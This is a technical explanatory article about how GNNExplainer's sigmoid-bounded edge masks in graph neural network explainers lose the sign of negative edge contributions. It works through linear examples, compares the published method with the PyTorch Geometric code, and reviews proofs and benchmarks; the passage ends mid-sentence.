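# Sigmoid-bounded masks in graph neural network explainers: saturated scores and lost negative contributions

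## Graph neural networks and the signed contribution of an edge

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions about graphs, such as whether a molecule is toxic or which subject a paper in a citation network belongs to. It computes a representation of each node by combining messages that travel along the graph's edges. Like most neural networks, it does not explain its predictions, so researchers have built explainers, methods that take a trained, frozen GNN and score parts of the input graph by their role in one prediction.

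*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the most influential explainers for graph neural networks. It learns a mask, a set of numbers that multiply the graph's messages or features and that a sigmoid function keeps between 0 and 1. Users read these numbers as importance scores. The scores may gather near 0 and 1, or stay close to one half, and then they rank the edges poorly. An edge that counts against the prediction can also receive the same small positive score as an edge with no effect. Judging either fault requires knowing what the edge actually contributed. For the simplest GNNs, that contribution can be calculated as a signed number.

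### Messages, scores and probabilities

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Each node has features, a short list of numbers. *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values* (Roth, 2026) represents a molecule as a graph in which every atom is a node and every chemical bond is an edge. An atom's features include its atomic number, formal charge and number of hydrogen atoms.

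A GNN works in rounds, or layers. In each round every node collects a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up, and uses the total to update its own representation. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit this one pattern, which they named message passing. If h stands for a node's current representation, one round at node v is

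new hᵥ = U( hᵥ, Σᵤ M(hᵥ, hᵤ) )

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. The function M produces the message and the function U does the updating, and training sets the weights inside both. After one round a node's representation depends on its immediate neighbours, after two rounds on nodes two steps away, and so on.

The last step turns representations into a score for each class. In node classification every node gets its own label. In graph classification, as Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, set out, the network first pools all the node representations into one and then labels the graph as a whole. With only two classes a single score z is enough: above zero it favours one class, below zero the other. The sigmoid function σ converts it into a probability:

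p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of one half. (The learned masks use the same function for a different job, and it helps to keep the two apart.)

A post-hoc explainer probes a trained model as a black box, without changing it. An instance-based explainer does this for one prediction at a time. The output is usually a list of edges or nodes, each with a score.

### A node with five incoming edges

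Take the smallest GNN that still passes messages: one round, sum aggregation, no nonlinear function and no constant term. He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, use this network for their first proofs. Its score at node v is

z = Σᵤ W xᵤ

where xᵤ holds the features of neighbour u and W is a row of trained weights. Every incoming edge adds one separate term to the score, and no term depends on any other. That term is the edge's contribution, c. So the question of what a given edge did to the score has an exact answer.

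Suppose each node has two features and W = (1, −0.5), and suppose five edges lead into v.

| Neighbour's features | Contribution c | Score without this edge | Probability without it | Kind of edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | +2 | −1.0 | 0.269 | positive |
| (1, 1) | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 | positive |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.731 | irrelevant |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 | negative |
| (0, 2) | −1 | 2.0 | 0.881 | negative |

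With all five edges, the score is 2 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.0 and the probability is 0.731. The network therefore predicts the class that positive scores favour, which is the class to explain. A positive edge raises the score of the explained class, a negative edge (sometimes called anti-significant) lowers it, and an irrelevant edge leaves it unchanged. The irrelevant edge in the table still carries a message, since its neighbour has features 1 and 2, but the contributions of those features cancel under these weights.

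He and Mishne trained a network of this form on a task with a known answer. Each graph had 2,000 nodes, ten of them red, ten blue and the rest gray, and the network had to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. The network reached perfect accuracy on the test graph. For a node in the red class, edges from red neighbours are positive, edges from blue neighbours are negative and edges from gray neighbours are irrelevant.

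These labels depend on the trained model and the class in question, and are not fixed properties of the edge. In the two-colour network, every sign flips if the class is blue instead of red. When He and Mishne added a third colour, with a separate score for each class, edges from blue and green neighbours no longer lowered the score for red. The network could learn evidence for each colour separately, without treating the other colours as evidence against it.

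### Occlusion and the edge gradient

The most direct way to measure an edge's effect is to delete the edge and run the network again. This is occlusion:

Occ(e) = z(with e) − z(without e)

In the example, deleting the +2 edge lowers the score from 1.0 to −1.0, so its occlusion is +2. This also flips the prediction to the other class. Deleting the −1 edge raises the score to 2.0, so its occlusion is −1. Occlusion requires running the network again for every edge.

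The alternative is to turn an edge down very slightly and see how fast the score responds. An unweighted graph offers nothing to turn down. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, an early study of the subject, noticed the difficulty: where edges have no features of their own, no gradient flows back to them, even though the presence of a connection is itself information. The usual remedy is to give each edge a weight ω that multiplies its message, and to set every weight to 1, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The edge gradient is then the derivative of the score with respect to that weight, with its sign kept:

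Grad(e) = ∂z / ∂ωₑ, taken at ω = 1

For the small linear network, z = Σ ωₑ cₑ, so the derivative of z with respect to ωₑ is cₑ. One backward pass computes the gradients for all edges.

Here occlusion and the edge gradient agree on every edge. A formula of Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explains why. They showed that the occlusion of an input equals the input's value times the average of its derivative as the input moves from zero to that value. An edge weight moves from 0 to 1, so

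Occ(e) = ∫₀¹ (∂z / ∂ωₑ) dωₑ

In a linear one-layer network, the derivative is constant along the whole path, so its average equals its value at the end. The contributions also add up, so deleting the +2 edge and the −1 edge together lowers the score by 1, to zero.

All of this holds for the score but not for the probability. Removing the +0.5 edge lowers the probability by 0.109, while removing the −0.5 edge raises it by only 0.087. The distortion grows as the network becomes more confident. At a score of 6, deleting an edge that contributes +2 moves the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982, a change that a reader could overlook. Roth avoids the problem by converting a classifier's output to log-odds, which for a two-class network is the score z, before dividing it among the parts of a molecule.

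### Where the two measures part

In larger networks, occlusion and the edge gradient can differ, and then neither is the single correct measure of an edge's contribution. One reason they differ is depth. If an undirected edge has a single weight ω, and a message crosses it in the first round and returns in the second, the weight enters that path twice, as ω². The derivative of ω² at 1 is 2, while the drop from 1 to 0 is 1, so the gradient is twice the occlusion. He and Mishne restore the agreement for linear networks of any depth by giving each edge a separate weight in each layer. The contributions within any one layer then sum to the score.

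Nonlinear functions cause bigger problems. Most GNNs pass their sums through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a hidden unit adds max(0, 1 − 2ω) to the score. The unit outputs 0 with the edge present (ω = 1) and 1 without it (ω = 0), so occlusion gives the edge a score of −1. The gradient at ω = 1 is 0, which marks the edge as irrelevant. Occlusion can also miss edges that matter. Baldassarre and Azizpour trained networks on a toy epidemic in which a sick neighbour can infect a node. If two neighbours are sick and either would be enough to infect the node, deleting one edge changes nothing, so occlusion scores both edges as irrelevant.

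Normalisation affects occlusion in particular. If the five-edge node averaged its messages instead of adding them, its score would be 1.0 / 5 = 0.2. Deleting the irrelevant edge would raise the average to 1.0 / 4 = 0.25, so occlusion would give that edge −0.05, although its message still contributes nothing. Something similar happens in the graph convolutional network, the architecture on which researchers test most explainers. In Gilmer and colleagues' formulation, it scales each message by the number of neighbours at both ends of the edge, so deleting an edge rescales the messages that remain. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020), observe that many edges may matter only for normalisation. Their method keeps the edge and replaces its message with a learned baseline.

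Because of these complications, the size of an edge's effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on how it is measured. Direction is still meaningful, though. Both measures can be negative, and a negative value means that the edge worked against the class.

### How a score loses its sign

A method can lose the sign of a contribution even without a sigmoid. Sensitivity analysis, one of the techniques that Baldassarre and Azizpour tested, squares the gradient. On the five edges it would give 4, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, so the +0.5 and −0.5 edges would get the same score. If these scores were read as support for the prediction, the −1 edge would rank second. Ancona and colleagues excluded a similar method, the absolute gradient, from their comparison because it does not distinguish positive from negative evidence.

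Guided backpropagation fails differently, by setting negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network. The reasoning, as Longa and colleagues describe it, is that features which lower the target's activation are noise. The same clipping would give the five edges scores of 2, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. This preserves the ranking of the positive edges but makes the two negative edges indistinguishable from the irrelevant one. A user could tell from a squared score that the −1 edge matters, but not from a clipped one.

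### What a user does with a minus sign

In *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained GNNs to predict whether a molecule causes mutations in DNA. They then masked one chemical group at a time and recorded how the prediction changed, which is occlusion applied to fragments instead of edges. In one molecule, the nitro, amino and quinone groups raised the predicted toxicity and a carboxyl group lowered it. Chemists already list the first three as causing mutations and the carboxyl group as counteracting them.

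A chemist who wants a safer molecule would remove or replace the nitro group and keep the carboxyl group. Unsigned scores cannot support that decision, because a high score would make the carboxyl group look like a cause of toxicity and a score near zero would make it look disposable. Roth makes the same complaint about GNNExplainer, whose scores indicate relevance but not direction.

Negative attributions can also suggest which groups to add to a molecule to reduce its toxicity. Wu and colleagues applied the method to a second kind of toxicity, the blocking of hERG, a potassium channel in the heart, and found an average attribution of −0.465 for carboxyl groups. In a published series of compounds, adding a carboxyl group to a molecule raised the concentration needed to block half of the channel's activity from 0.8 to 76.8 micromolar, making the molecule a nearly hundredfold weaker blocker.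 Adding an amide group, which had an average attribution of only −0.069, raised it to 17.1 micromolar. The researchers looked for such examples after the fact, so the examples illustrate a use of the attributions but do not measure how often choosing groups this way would work.

Their mutation study also shows a drawback of measuring attribution in probabilities. The amino group, which is known to be toxic, received an attribution of only 0.003 because the remaining toxic groups kept the predicted probability close to 1 after it was removed. Using log-odds would correct the part of this effect that comes from the sigmoid, but not any redundancy inside the network.

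The sign of an attribution can also reveal a fault in the model. Chemists consider the isocyanate group a cause of mutations, but its attributions were always negative. Wu and colleagues traced the error to the training data, where only nine molecules contained the group and seven of those were non-toxic. The network had learned to associate isocyanate with lower toxicity, and so it misclassified the one toxic isocyanate compound in the test set.

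## How GNNExplainer builds and trains its mask

Occlusion and the edge gradient score one edge at a time, so they can miss edges that matter only in combination, like the two sick neighbours in the toy epidemic. In a similar example from *GNNExplainer*, an edge may matter only because another path closes a cycle with it, and no sum of separate edge scores can describe their joint effect. The method therefore searches for a whole subgraph, using a mask to make the search computationally feasible.

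### The search for a subgraph

To explain the prediction at node v, the method starts from v's computation graph, which consists of every node and edge whose messages can reach v within the network's layers. Nothing outside it can affect the prediction. Inside it, the method looks for a small subgraph G_S that leaves the network as certain as possible of its answer. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

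MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S)

Here Y is the predicted class and H is entropy, −Σ p log p over the classes. Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, write the first term as the entropy of the prediction on the full computation graph. This term is constant because the GNN's weights stay frozen, so maximising mutual information means minimising the second term, the network's uncertainty when given only the subgraph. A size cap, K_M, keeps the subgraph small.

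Trying every subset of edges works only for tiny graphs. The five edges in the earlier example have 32 subsets, but 100 edges have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

### From subgraphs to edge probabilities

GNNExplainer avoids this problem by assigning each edge a probability of being kept, rather than treating it as either in or out. An adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node and a 1 wherever an edge joins two of them. GNNExplainer replaces each 1 with the edge's probability, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The subgraph is now random, so the goal is to minimise the average entropy over all possible subgraphs.

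That average still runs over 2¹⁰⁰ subgraphs, so the method makes two simplifications. It treats the edges as independent, each with its own probability of being included (a mean-field approximation). It also computes the entropy for one average graph instead of averaging the entropies of many subgraphs. With independent edges, the average graph is the matrix of probabilities, and the network needs to run only once.

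The paper justifies the swap with Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function to the function of an average. If the entropy were a convex function of the graph, it argues, the new objective would be an upper bound on the old one, so pushing down the new one would keep the old one down too. But for a convex function f the inequality runs the other way:

f(average graph) ≤ average of f(graph)

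The new objective, the loss on the average graph, would be a lower bound on the old one, the average loss over possible graphs, so a low value would not guarantee that the old one is low. An example with one edge shows the direction of the bound, using −log p, the loss the method finally adopts, in place of entropy. Suppose a node's only edge contributes +2 to its score, and the method keeps that edge with probability one half. The average graph has a score of 1 and a loss of 0.313. The two possible graphs have a score of 2 with the edge and 0 without it, and their losses of 0.127 and 0.693 average 0.410.

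The method's practical case depends little on this step, since the paper concedes that convexity does not hold for neural networks and relies on experiments instead. In those experiments, minimising the objective with added penalties often led to good explanations. The derivation does, however, explain why mask values range from 0 to 1 and why the method uses a sigmoid. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, but gradient descent can move a number outside that range. The method therefore trains an unbounded mask logit m for each edge and uses the mask value ω = σ(m), which is always a valid probability. The paper introduces the sigmoid only to map the mask into this range, and the argument would work equally well with any other smooth function that did so.

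Reading the mask values as probabilities has limits, because GNNExplainer never samples a subgraph from them. It runs the network on a graph with every message scaled down, so ω = 0.7 means in practice that 70 per cent of a message gets through. Treating edges as independent also loses part of what motivated the search for a subgraph. In the epidemic, either sick neighbour alone explains the infection, but independent edges cannot express "keep either one but not both". With a probability of one half each, they would keep both in a quarter of draws and neither in another quarter.

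### From low entropy to a chosen class

Low entropy is an odd target for an explanation because it rewards certainty about any class. At the five-edge node, the full graph gives the predicted class a probability of 0.731, with an entropy of 0.582. Keeping only the two negative edges, which count against the prediction, gives a score of −1.5, a probability of 0.182 and an entropy of 0.475. By this measure, those two edges explain the prediction better than the full graph does.

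In practice, GNNExplainer avoids the problem by optimising cross-entropy instead of entropy. Cross-entropy here is −log of the probability of one chosen class, so the loss is 0.313 for the full graph and 1.701 for the two negative edges. If the chosen class is the one the network predicted, the mask is meant to explain why the network made that prediction. A user can also choose another class, such as the true label of a misclassified node, and ask what would lead the network to predict it.

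For the linear two-class network, the prediction loss is now

−log σ( Σₑ ωₑ cₑ )

where cₑ is the contribution of edge e. The signed contributions are still inside the loss. What the best mask does with the negative ones is a separate question, which depends on this loss and on the allowed range of ω.

### The working objective

With its penalties, the objective for the edge mask is

loss = −log P( y | A ⊙ σ(M), X ) + α Σₑ ωₑ + β · meanₑ h(ωₑ)

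A is the adjacency matrix, M holds the mask logits, ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, X holds the node features and y is the chosen class. The size penalty, with weight α, charges for the sum of the mask values and takes over the job of the cap K_M during training. The entropy penalty, with weight β, uses

h(ω) = −ω log ω − (1 − ω) log(1 − ω)

which is 0.693 at one half and falls to zero at 0 and 1. It measures the indecision of the mask, whereas the entropy in the original search measured the uncertainty of the network's prediction. Its purpose is to bring the fractional graph back towards a real subgraph, in which every edge is either present or absent.

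A second mask can cover the node features, with its own size and entropy penalties. In the paper it has one number per feature, which all nodes in the subgraph share. Multiplying features by this mask has a weakness that the paper points out: an important feature may have a value of zero or close to it, and then multiplication changes almost nothing. So the paper blends each feature with Z, a random draw from the values the feature takes in the data:

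X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F

Here X_S holds the original features and F is the feature mask. A mask value of 1 keeps the original feature and a value of 0 replaces it with the draw.

Later restatements often drop the blending. Spinelli and colleagues use a plain multiplication, X ⊙ σ(Mₓ), as does the code in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* offers three kinds of node mask: one number per node, one per feature, or one for every feature of every node. With the third kind, a feature whose value is zero receives no gradient, and the code gives it an importance of exactly 0. Yet zero can be informative, as in Roth's molecular graphs, where a formal charge of zero marks a neutral atom.

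### The paper and the code

Many users meet GNNExplainer through a library, and the library's version differs from the published one in several ways.

| Setting | Paper | PyTorch Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100 to 300 | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Edge size penalty (α) | 0.005 | 0.005, summed over edges |
| Edge entropy penalty (β) | no weight listed | 1.0, averaged over edges |
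| Feature size penalty | 0.1 | 1.0, averaged |
| Feature entropy penalty | no weight listed | 0.1, averaged |
| Graph Laplacian penalty | 0.5 | none |
| Edge mask multiplies | the adjacency matrix | the messages in each layer |
| Feature mask | blends in sampled values | multiplies the features |

The penalty weights in the right-hand column come from the source code of PyTorch Geometric 2.5.0. The documentation for version 2.7.0, *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.GNNExplainer*, still gives 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.01 but omits the penalty weights. The version of GNNExplainer in the Deep Graph Library (DGL), a rival package, uses the same four weights, number of steps and learning rate. The paper's own list of weights has no value for the entropy weight, so the value of 1.0 is a software convention.

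The size penalty is a sum over edges and the entropy penalty is an average, so their balance changes as graphs grow. If one edge's mask value moves from 0.5 to 0, the size penalty falls by 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025, however large the graph. The entropy penalty falls by 0.693 divided by the number of edges, which is 0.139 with five edges but only 0.0007 with 1,000. The two reductions are equal at about 277 edges. The default weights therefore mainly push mask values towards 0 or 1 in a small molecule, but mainly shrink the mask in a large social network.

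PyTorch Geometric's documentation advises users to adjust the size weight to the average number of edges per node, especially when that average is higher than in the original paper's datasets. It also says the code multiplies this weight by the number of nodes in the explanation, but the code multiplies it by the sum of the edge mask values. DIG, another graph learning package, sums the feature size penalty, while PyTorch Geometric averages it. For 1,000 features with mask values of 0.5 and a penalty weight of 1, the penalty is 500 in DIG and 0.5 in PyTorch Geometric.

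It is harder to find where the code applies the edge mask. Lightrun's *Edge masking in GNNExplainer implementation* reproduces a question from a user of PyTorch Geometric 2.0.2 who concluded that the library had left out edge masking. The user could see the training loop multiply the node features by their mask, but saw no similar step for the edges. The user also pointed out that the original GNNExplainer code has a function that masks the adjacency matrix.

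In recent versions, at least, the masking happens inside the GNN's own layers. *utils.py*, from version 2.6.1 as packaged by the Linux distribution Debian, gives every message-passing layer the same logits. Each layer then applies the sigmoid and multiplies every message by its mask value before adding or averaging the messages, as PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* shows. An edge thus has one mask value for all layers, even if its message helps the prediction in one layer and hurts it in another. Some networks also add a self-loop, an edge from each node to itself. The code fixes the weight of these loops at 1, so what a node passes to itself this way never appears in the edge mask.

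### One training run

The code first draws the logits at random from a normal distribution centered on zero. For edges, the standard deviation is √(2/N), where N is the number of nodes in the graph. In a graph of 100 nodes it is 0.14, so most mask values start between about 0.46 and 0.54. In a graph of six nodes it is 0.58, and most start between about 0.36 and 0.64. Node and feature logits have a standard deviation of 0.1 regardless of graph size.

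Mask training therefore starts from a graph whose messages are all at roughly half strength. With every ω at one half, the five-edge node has a score of 0.5 instead of 1.0, and a probability of 0.622 instead of 0.731. In a deeper network the reduction compounds, so a message that crosses two masked edges arrives at about a quarter of its strength. The GNN may not have been trained on messages this weak, so its predictions from them may be less reliable.

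At each step the code runs the frozen GNN on the masked graph, computes the loss and backpropagates the gradient to the logits. Adam, a form of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each parameter, then updates the logits. For the five-edge node at the start of training, the prediction loss is 0.474, the size penalty is 0.0125 and the entropy penalty is 0.693. The entropy penalty is the largest term, but its slope is zero at one half, so it does not affect a mask value until that value has moved away from one half. How far the values then move depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the shape of the sigmoid.

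In the first step, PyTorch Geometric leaves out both penalties and checks which logits receive a gradient from the prediction alone. A comment in the code describes these as the edges and nodes involved in making the prediction. Later steps apply the penalties only to these logits, and at the end the code sets the scores of all others to exactly 0. The code for zeroing the scores is in Debian's *base.py*, from version 2.7.0, which also applies the sigmoid a last time to turn the trained logits into scores.

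The check mainly removes edges too far from the node to affect it, but it can also remove others. In the linear example, the irrelevant edge contributes exactly zero, so it has no gradient and gets a score of exactly 0. Trained weights seldom cancel exactly, and an edge with a tiny contribution passes the check. A ReLU can cause the check to remove an edge that matters. For example, an edge might act only through a unit that outputs max(0, ω − 0.6). At the starting value of about one half, the unit is off and the gradient is zero, so the edge ends with a score of 0, although deleting it from the original graph would lower the output by 0.4.

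GNNExplainer's last step turns the mask into a subgraph. It finds the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least size K_M, rather than using a fixed threshold such as 0.5, and then keeps the connected component that contains the explained node. K_M is the size of the known answer for synthetic graphs and 10 for real ones. Only the order of the mask values matters, so values of 0.52 and 0.48 select the same edges as 0.99 and 0.01. If several edges tie at the threshold, all of them are included, so a mask with many equal values can produce a subgraph much larger than K_M.

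PyTorch Geometric's explainer algorithm returns the mask values themselves and leaves any thresholding to later processing. These values began as probabilities of keeping each edge, but the GNNExplainer paper already used them as importance scores as well as to pick a subgraph. It measured accuracy by checking whether edges in the ground-truth explanation scored higher than the rest.

### Zero weight and deletion

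Multiplying a message by 0 has the same effect within that layer as deleting the edge if the node adds up its messages, but not if it averages them. A reply in *Question about GNNExplainer*, a thread in DGL's user forum, confirmed that an edge with zero weight still counts in the denominator of a mean. When the user who had asked about this objected that fractional weights would also make the combined features smaller than normal, the reply was that this effect is intended, and that an edge is less important if smaller features make no difference to the prediction.

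Counting masked edges in the average is reasonable when masking one edge, but it causes a problem when the explanation keeps only a few. Suppose the five-edge node averages its messages, and the mask keeps the +2 edge and sets the other four to 0. The masked score is 2/5 = 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.599. If a user then extracts the +2 edge as a subgraph and runs the network on it, the denominator falls to 1, the score rises to 2 and the probability rises to 0.881. A test on the extracted subgraph would therefore evaluate the edge using a different score from the one used in training.

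The choice between zero weight and deletion depends on what the user wants to know. Giving an edge zero weight measures only the effect of its message, while deleting it also includes the effect of having one neighbour fewer. This is why, in the earlier example, deleting the irrelevant edge raises the averaging node's score but giving it zero weight leaves the score unchanged.

Scaling a message also differs from changing the edge itself in other architectures. In a graph convolutional network, PyTorch Geometric's mask does not change the neighbour counts that scale the messages. If the network recomputed those counts from a masked adjacency matrix, as the paper's formula would allow, turning down one edge would strengthen the messages on others. Attention networks give each incoming message a share of a fixed total, and setting a message to 0 after the shares are computed does not redistribute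 its share to the others. If a network takes the maximum of the messages instead of their sum, a zeroed message can even exceed the real ones. For example, if two neighbours send −1 and −2, deleting the first message leaves a maximum of −2, but multiplying it by 0 gives a maximum of 0.

### The formula in use in 2026

GNNExplainer remains a standard tool. It is still in the documentation for PyTorch Geometric 2.8.0, and researchers still apply it to new problems. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directed graph neural networks with partial directed coherence for seizure prediction*, trained a GNN to recognise the minutes before an epileptic seizure from scalp electrode recordings. Each electrode is a node, and each directed edge has a weight that estimates how strongly one electrode's signal influences another's. One dataset came from 68 patients who later had surgery that stopped their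 disabling seizures.

To explain the trained network, the team froze it and optimised a randomly initialised edge mask to maximise mutual information, as in the original 2019 method. They chose this method partly because gradient-based scores can saturate on discrete adjacency matrices, an argument the original paper also made. They then multiplied each mask value by the edge's original weight to get the edge's importance. Another algorithm used these products to rank electrodes as sources or receivers of influence.

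The score is the explainer's mask value multiplied by the strength of the connection. A connection of strength 0.8 with a mask value of 0.5 scores 0.40, while one of strength 0.3 with a mask value of 0.9 scores only 0.27. A strong connection can therefore rank high even if training has barely changed its mask value. The team presents its results as evidence at the level of the electrodes and does not claim to have located the source of the seizures in the brain.

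## Why the best bounded mask deletes negative edges

GNNExplainer's prediction loss falls whenever the score of the explained class rises. A mask that can only reduce edge weights can raise that score only by removing the edges that lower it. Two short proofs by He, Mishne, Akbar Rafiey and Yusu Wang make this precise, one for a linear one-layer network and one for a single edge in a larger network. Both describe the best possible mask, regardless of how it is trained.

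### The linear network

Without penalties, the loss for the linear two-class network is −log σ( Σₑ ωₑ cₑ ). The sigmoid and the logarithm are both increasing functions, so the loss is lowest when the masked score Σₑ ωₑ cₑ is highest. Each edge adds its own term to that sum, so the best weight for one edge does not depend on the others. If cₑ is positive, the term ωₑ cₑ is largest at ωₑ = 1. If cₑ is negative, the term is largest at ωₑ = 0, because any other allowed weight makes it negative. If cₑ is zero, every weight gives the same result.

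According to Proposition 4.1 in He and Mishne's paper, the mutual information between the prediction and the subgraph is highest when the subgraph consists of the edges with positive contributions. For the five-edge node, with contributions of +2, +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, the best mask is therefore 1, 1, any value, 0, 0. The masked score is 2.5, and the network's confidence rises from 0.731 on the full graph to 0.924 on the explanation.

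The mask correctly identifies the edges that support the prediction, but its values are misleading as importance scores. Deleting the −1 edge from the original graph changes the score twice as much as deleting the +0.5 edge, yet the −1 edge gets a mask value of 0 and the +0.5 edge gets 1. The mask also removes every edge that lowered the network's confidence, so it does not show why that confidence was only 73 per cent.

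Neither of the shortcuts in GNNExplainer's derivation causes the best mask to delete negative edges. One shortcut replaces the average loss over random subgraphs with the loss on an average graph, and the two generally differ. But at the best mask, every edge except the irrelevant one is either certainly in or certainly out, so all the possible subgraphs have the same score as the average graph and both losses equal 0.079.

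The other shortcut replaced entropy with cross-entropy. For the five-edge node, minimizing entropy also deletes the negative edges. With two classes, entropy depends only on how far the score is from zero, and it falls as that distance grows. Keeping only the positive edges gives a score of 2.5, while keeping only the negative ones gives −1.5, so the positive edges give lower entropy. The same is true in any linear network that predicts the explained class, because a full score above zero means that the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones in total.

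Averaging the messages doesn't change which edges the best mask deletes either, as long as masked edges still count in the denominator. All five contributions are divided by five, so their signs stay the same.

### What the size penalty removes

The size penalty charges α for each unit of mask value. Raising an edge's weight slightly lowers the prediction loss at a rate of (1 − p)c, where p is the network's probability on the masked graph, and raises the penalty at a rate of α. So an edge earns its place only if

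(1 − p) c > α

An irrelevant edge can never satisfy this condition, so any positive size penalty sends its mask value to 0, along with those of the negative edges. A large enough penalty also removes positive edges. The table shows the best masks for three values of α.

| | No penalty | α = 0.005 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge with c = +2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge with c = +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edge with c = 0 | any value | 0 | 0 |
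| Edge with c = −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge with c = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked score | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Probability | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.881 |

With α = 0.1 and both positive edges in place, 1 − p is 0.076, so an edge must contribute more than 1.32 to stay, and the +0.5 edge is removed. Removing it lowers the probability, which reduces the threshold to 0.84. The +2 edge exceeds this threshold, but the +0.5 edge still does not. The total loss is 0.279 with both edges and 0.227 with only the +2 edge. The +0.5 edge therefore gets the same score as the edge that most strongly opposes the prediction, even though it supports the prediction.

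On this node, PyTorch Geometric's default penalty of 0.005 removes only edges that contribute less than about 0.07. That threshold rises as p approaches 1. At a masked score of 6, 1 − p is only 0.0025, so the same penalty removes any edge that contributes less than about 2.

The best mask can give different scores to edges that contribute equally. Take a node with ten incoming edges that contribute +1 each. With α = 0.005 and no entropy penalty, the loss is lowest when the ten mask values add up to about 5.3, however that total is divided. All ten could be 0.53, or five could be 1, one 0.3 and four 0. In a confident network, an edge with a score near 0 may therefore be negative, irrelevant, or positive but unneeded.

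The entropy penalty does not rescue any of the edges in the table. It is zero when every mask value is 0 or 1, so adding it cannot make another mask better than one that was already the best and already had only those values. (It does affect how training gets there.)

### One edge in a larger network

In deeper networks, an edge's contribution varies with its own weight and the weights of other edges. In Proposition 4.2, He and Mishne therefore vary one weight and hold the others fixed. The best weight is 1 if the edge gradient ∂z/∂ω is positive at every ω between 0 and 1, and 0 if it is negative throughout that range.

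If the gradient of the score z with respect to ω is positive over the whole range of ω, then z increases with ω. The log-probability of the explained class, log σ(z), increases with z, so it also increases with ω and reaches its maximum at the top of the range. If the gradient is negative throughout, the same reasoning puts the maximum at the bottom. The proof doesn't require the network to be linear, but it does require the gradient to keep one sign, which He and Mishne acknowledge is a strong condition.

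It also assumes two classes. With three or more, the probability of a class depends on the scores of the other classes too. An edge can therefore leave the score for red unchanged but lower the probability of red by raising the score for blue. By the definition used so far, this edge is irrelevant to red, but the best mask still deletes it.

The more serious limitation is that the result concerns one edge at a time. Consider a linear two-layer network in which node v has a neighbour w, and w has a neighbour u. Let the features of w count −1 towards v's score, and let the features of u, which reach v only through w, count +3. If the edge from u to w has weight ω₁ and the edge from w to v has weight ω₂, the score is

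z = 3ω₁ω₂ − ω₂

The full graph scores 2. The gradient for ω₂ is 3ω₁ − 1, so whether the edge from w to v is positive or negative depends on how much of u's message gets through. The best value of ω₂ is 1 when ω₁ is 1 and 0 when ω₁ is 0. When both are 0, raising ω₁ alone gains nothing. Applying the proposition to each edge in turn could therefore stop at an empty graph with a score of 0, although the best mask keeps both edges. The sign of a single gradient is not enough to predict which edges the best mask keeps.

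The original paper gives some reason to think that such joint effects matter. *GNNExplainer* reported results 17.1 per cent better on average than the alternatives it tested, and up to 43.0 per cent better on the hardest dataset, TREE-GRID, where the correct explanation is a whole grid of nodes. Gradients were among those alternatives, so GNNExplainer's masks probably reflect more than the signs of the gradients.

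However, those synthetic datasets are a poor guide. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), a critical review of explanation methods, describes a later comparison in which simple baselines almost always beat the specialised explainers on these datasets. One such baseline was PageRank, which ranks nodes by how well connected they are. A high score on such a dataset may therefore reflect the shape of the graph more than anything the network learned.

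### The red-and-blue benchmark

Researchers observed the deletion of negative edges in an experiment before anyone had proved it. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) built three synthetic benchmarks for explainers. He and Mishne report that they found GNNExplainer fails to distinguish negative evidence from irrelevant evidence. According to Chaszczewicz, GNNExplainer had mixed results across the benchmarks, and no method mastered all three.

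Faber and his co-authors wanted benchmarks with known answers because they distrusted the usual test, which removes the explanation from the graph and measures the change in output. Removal fails when evidence is redundant, and it also produces graphs unlike those in the training data. But known answers can also mislead, because a network may learn to predict one class by default, through a constant term, and use only evidence for the other. No explainer could then find evidence for the default class, since the network does not use any.

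The test for negative evidence avoids these traps because it is very simple. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* runs it on a one-layer network, while the other two experiments use four layers by default. He and Mishne's two-colour task repeats this test. Their network has no constant term, so it cannot favour a colour by default, and every edge has an exact contribution to compare with its mask value.

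They trained the network on four random graphs and explained its predictions on a fifth. For comparison, they introduced Positive Gradients, a rule that gives an edge a score of 1 if its gradient exceeds a small threshold ε and 0 otherwise. The rule needs one backward pass and no mask training.

To compare the two sets of scores they used cosine similarity. For lists of scores a and b this is
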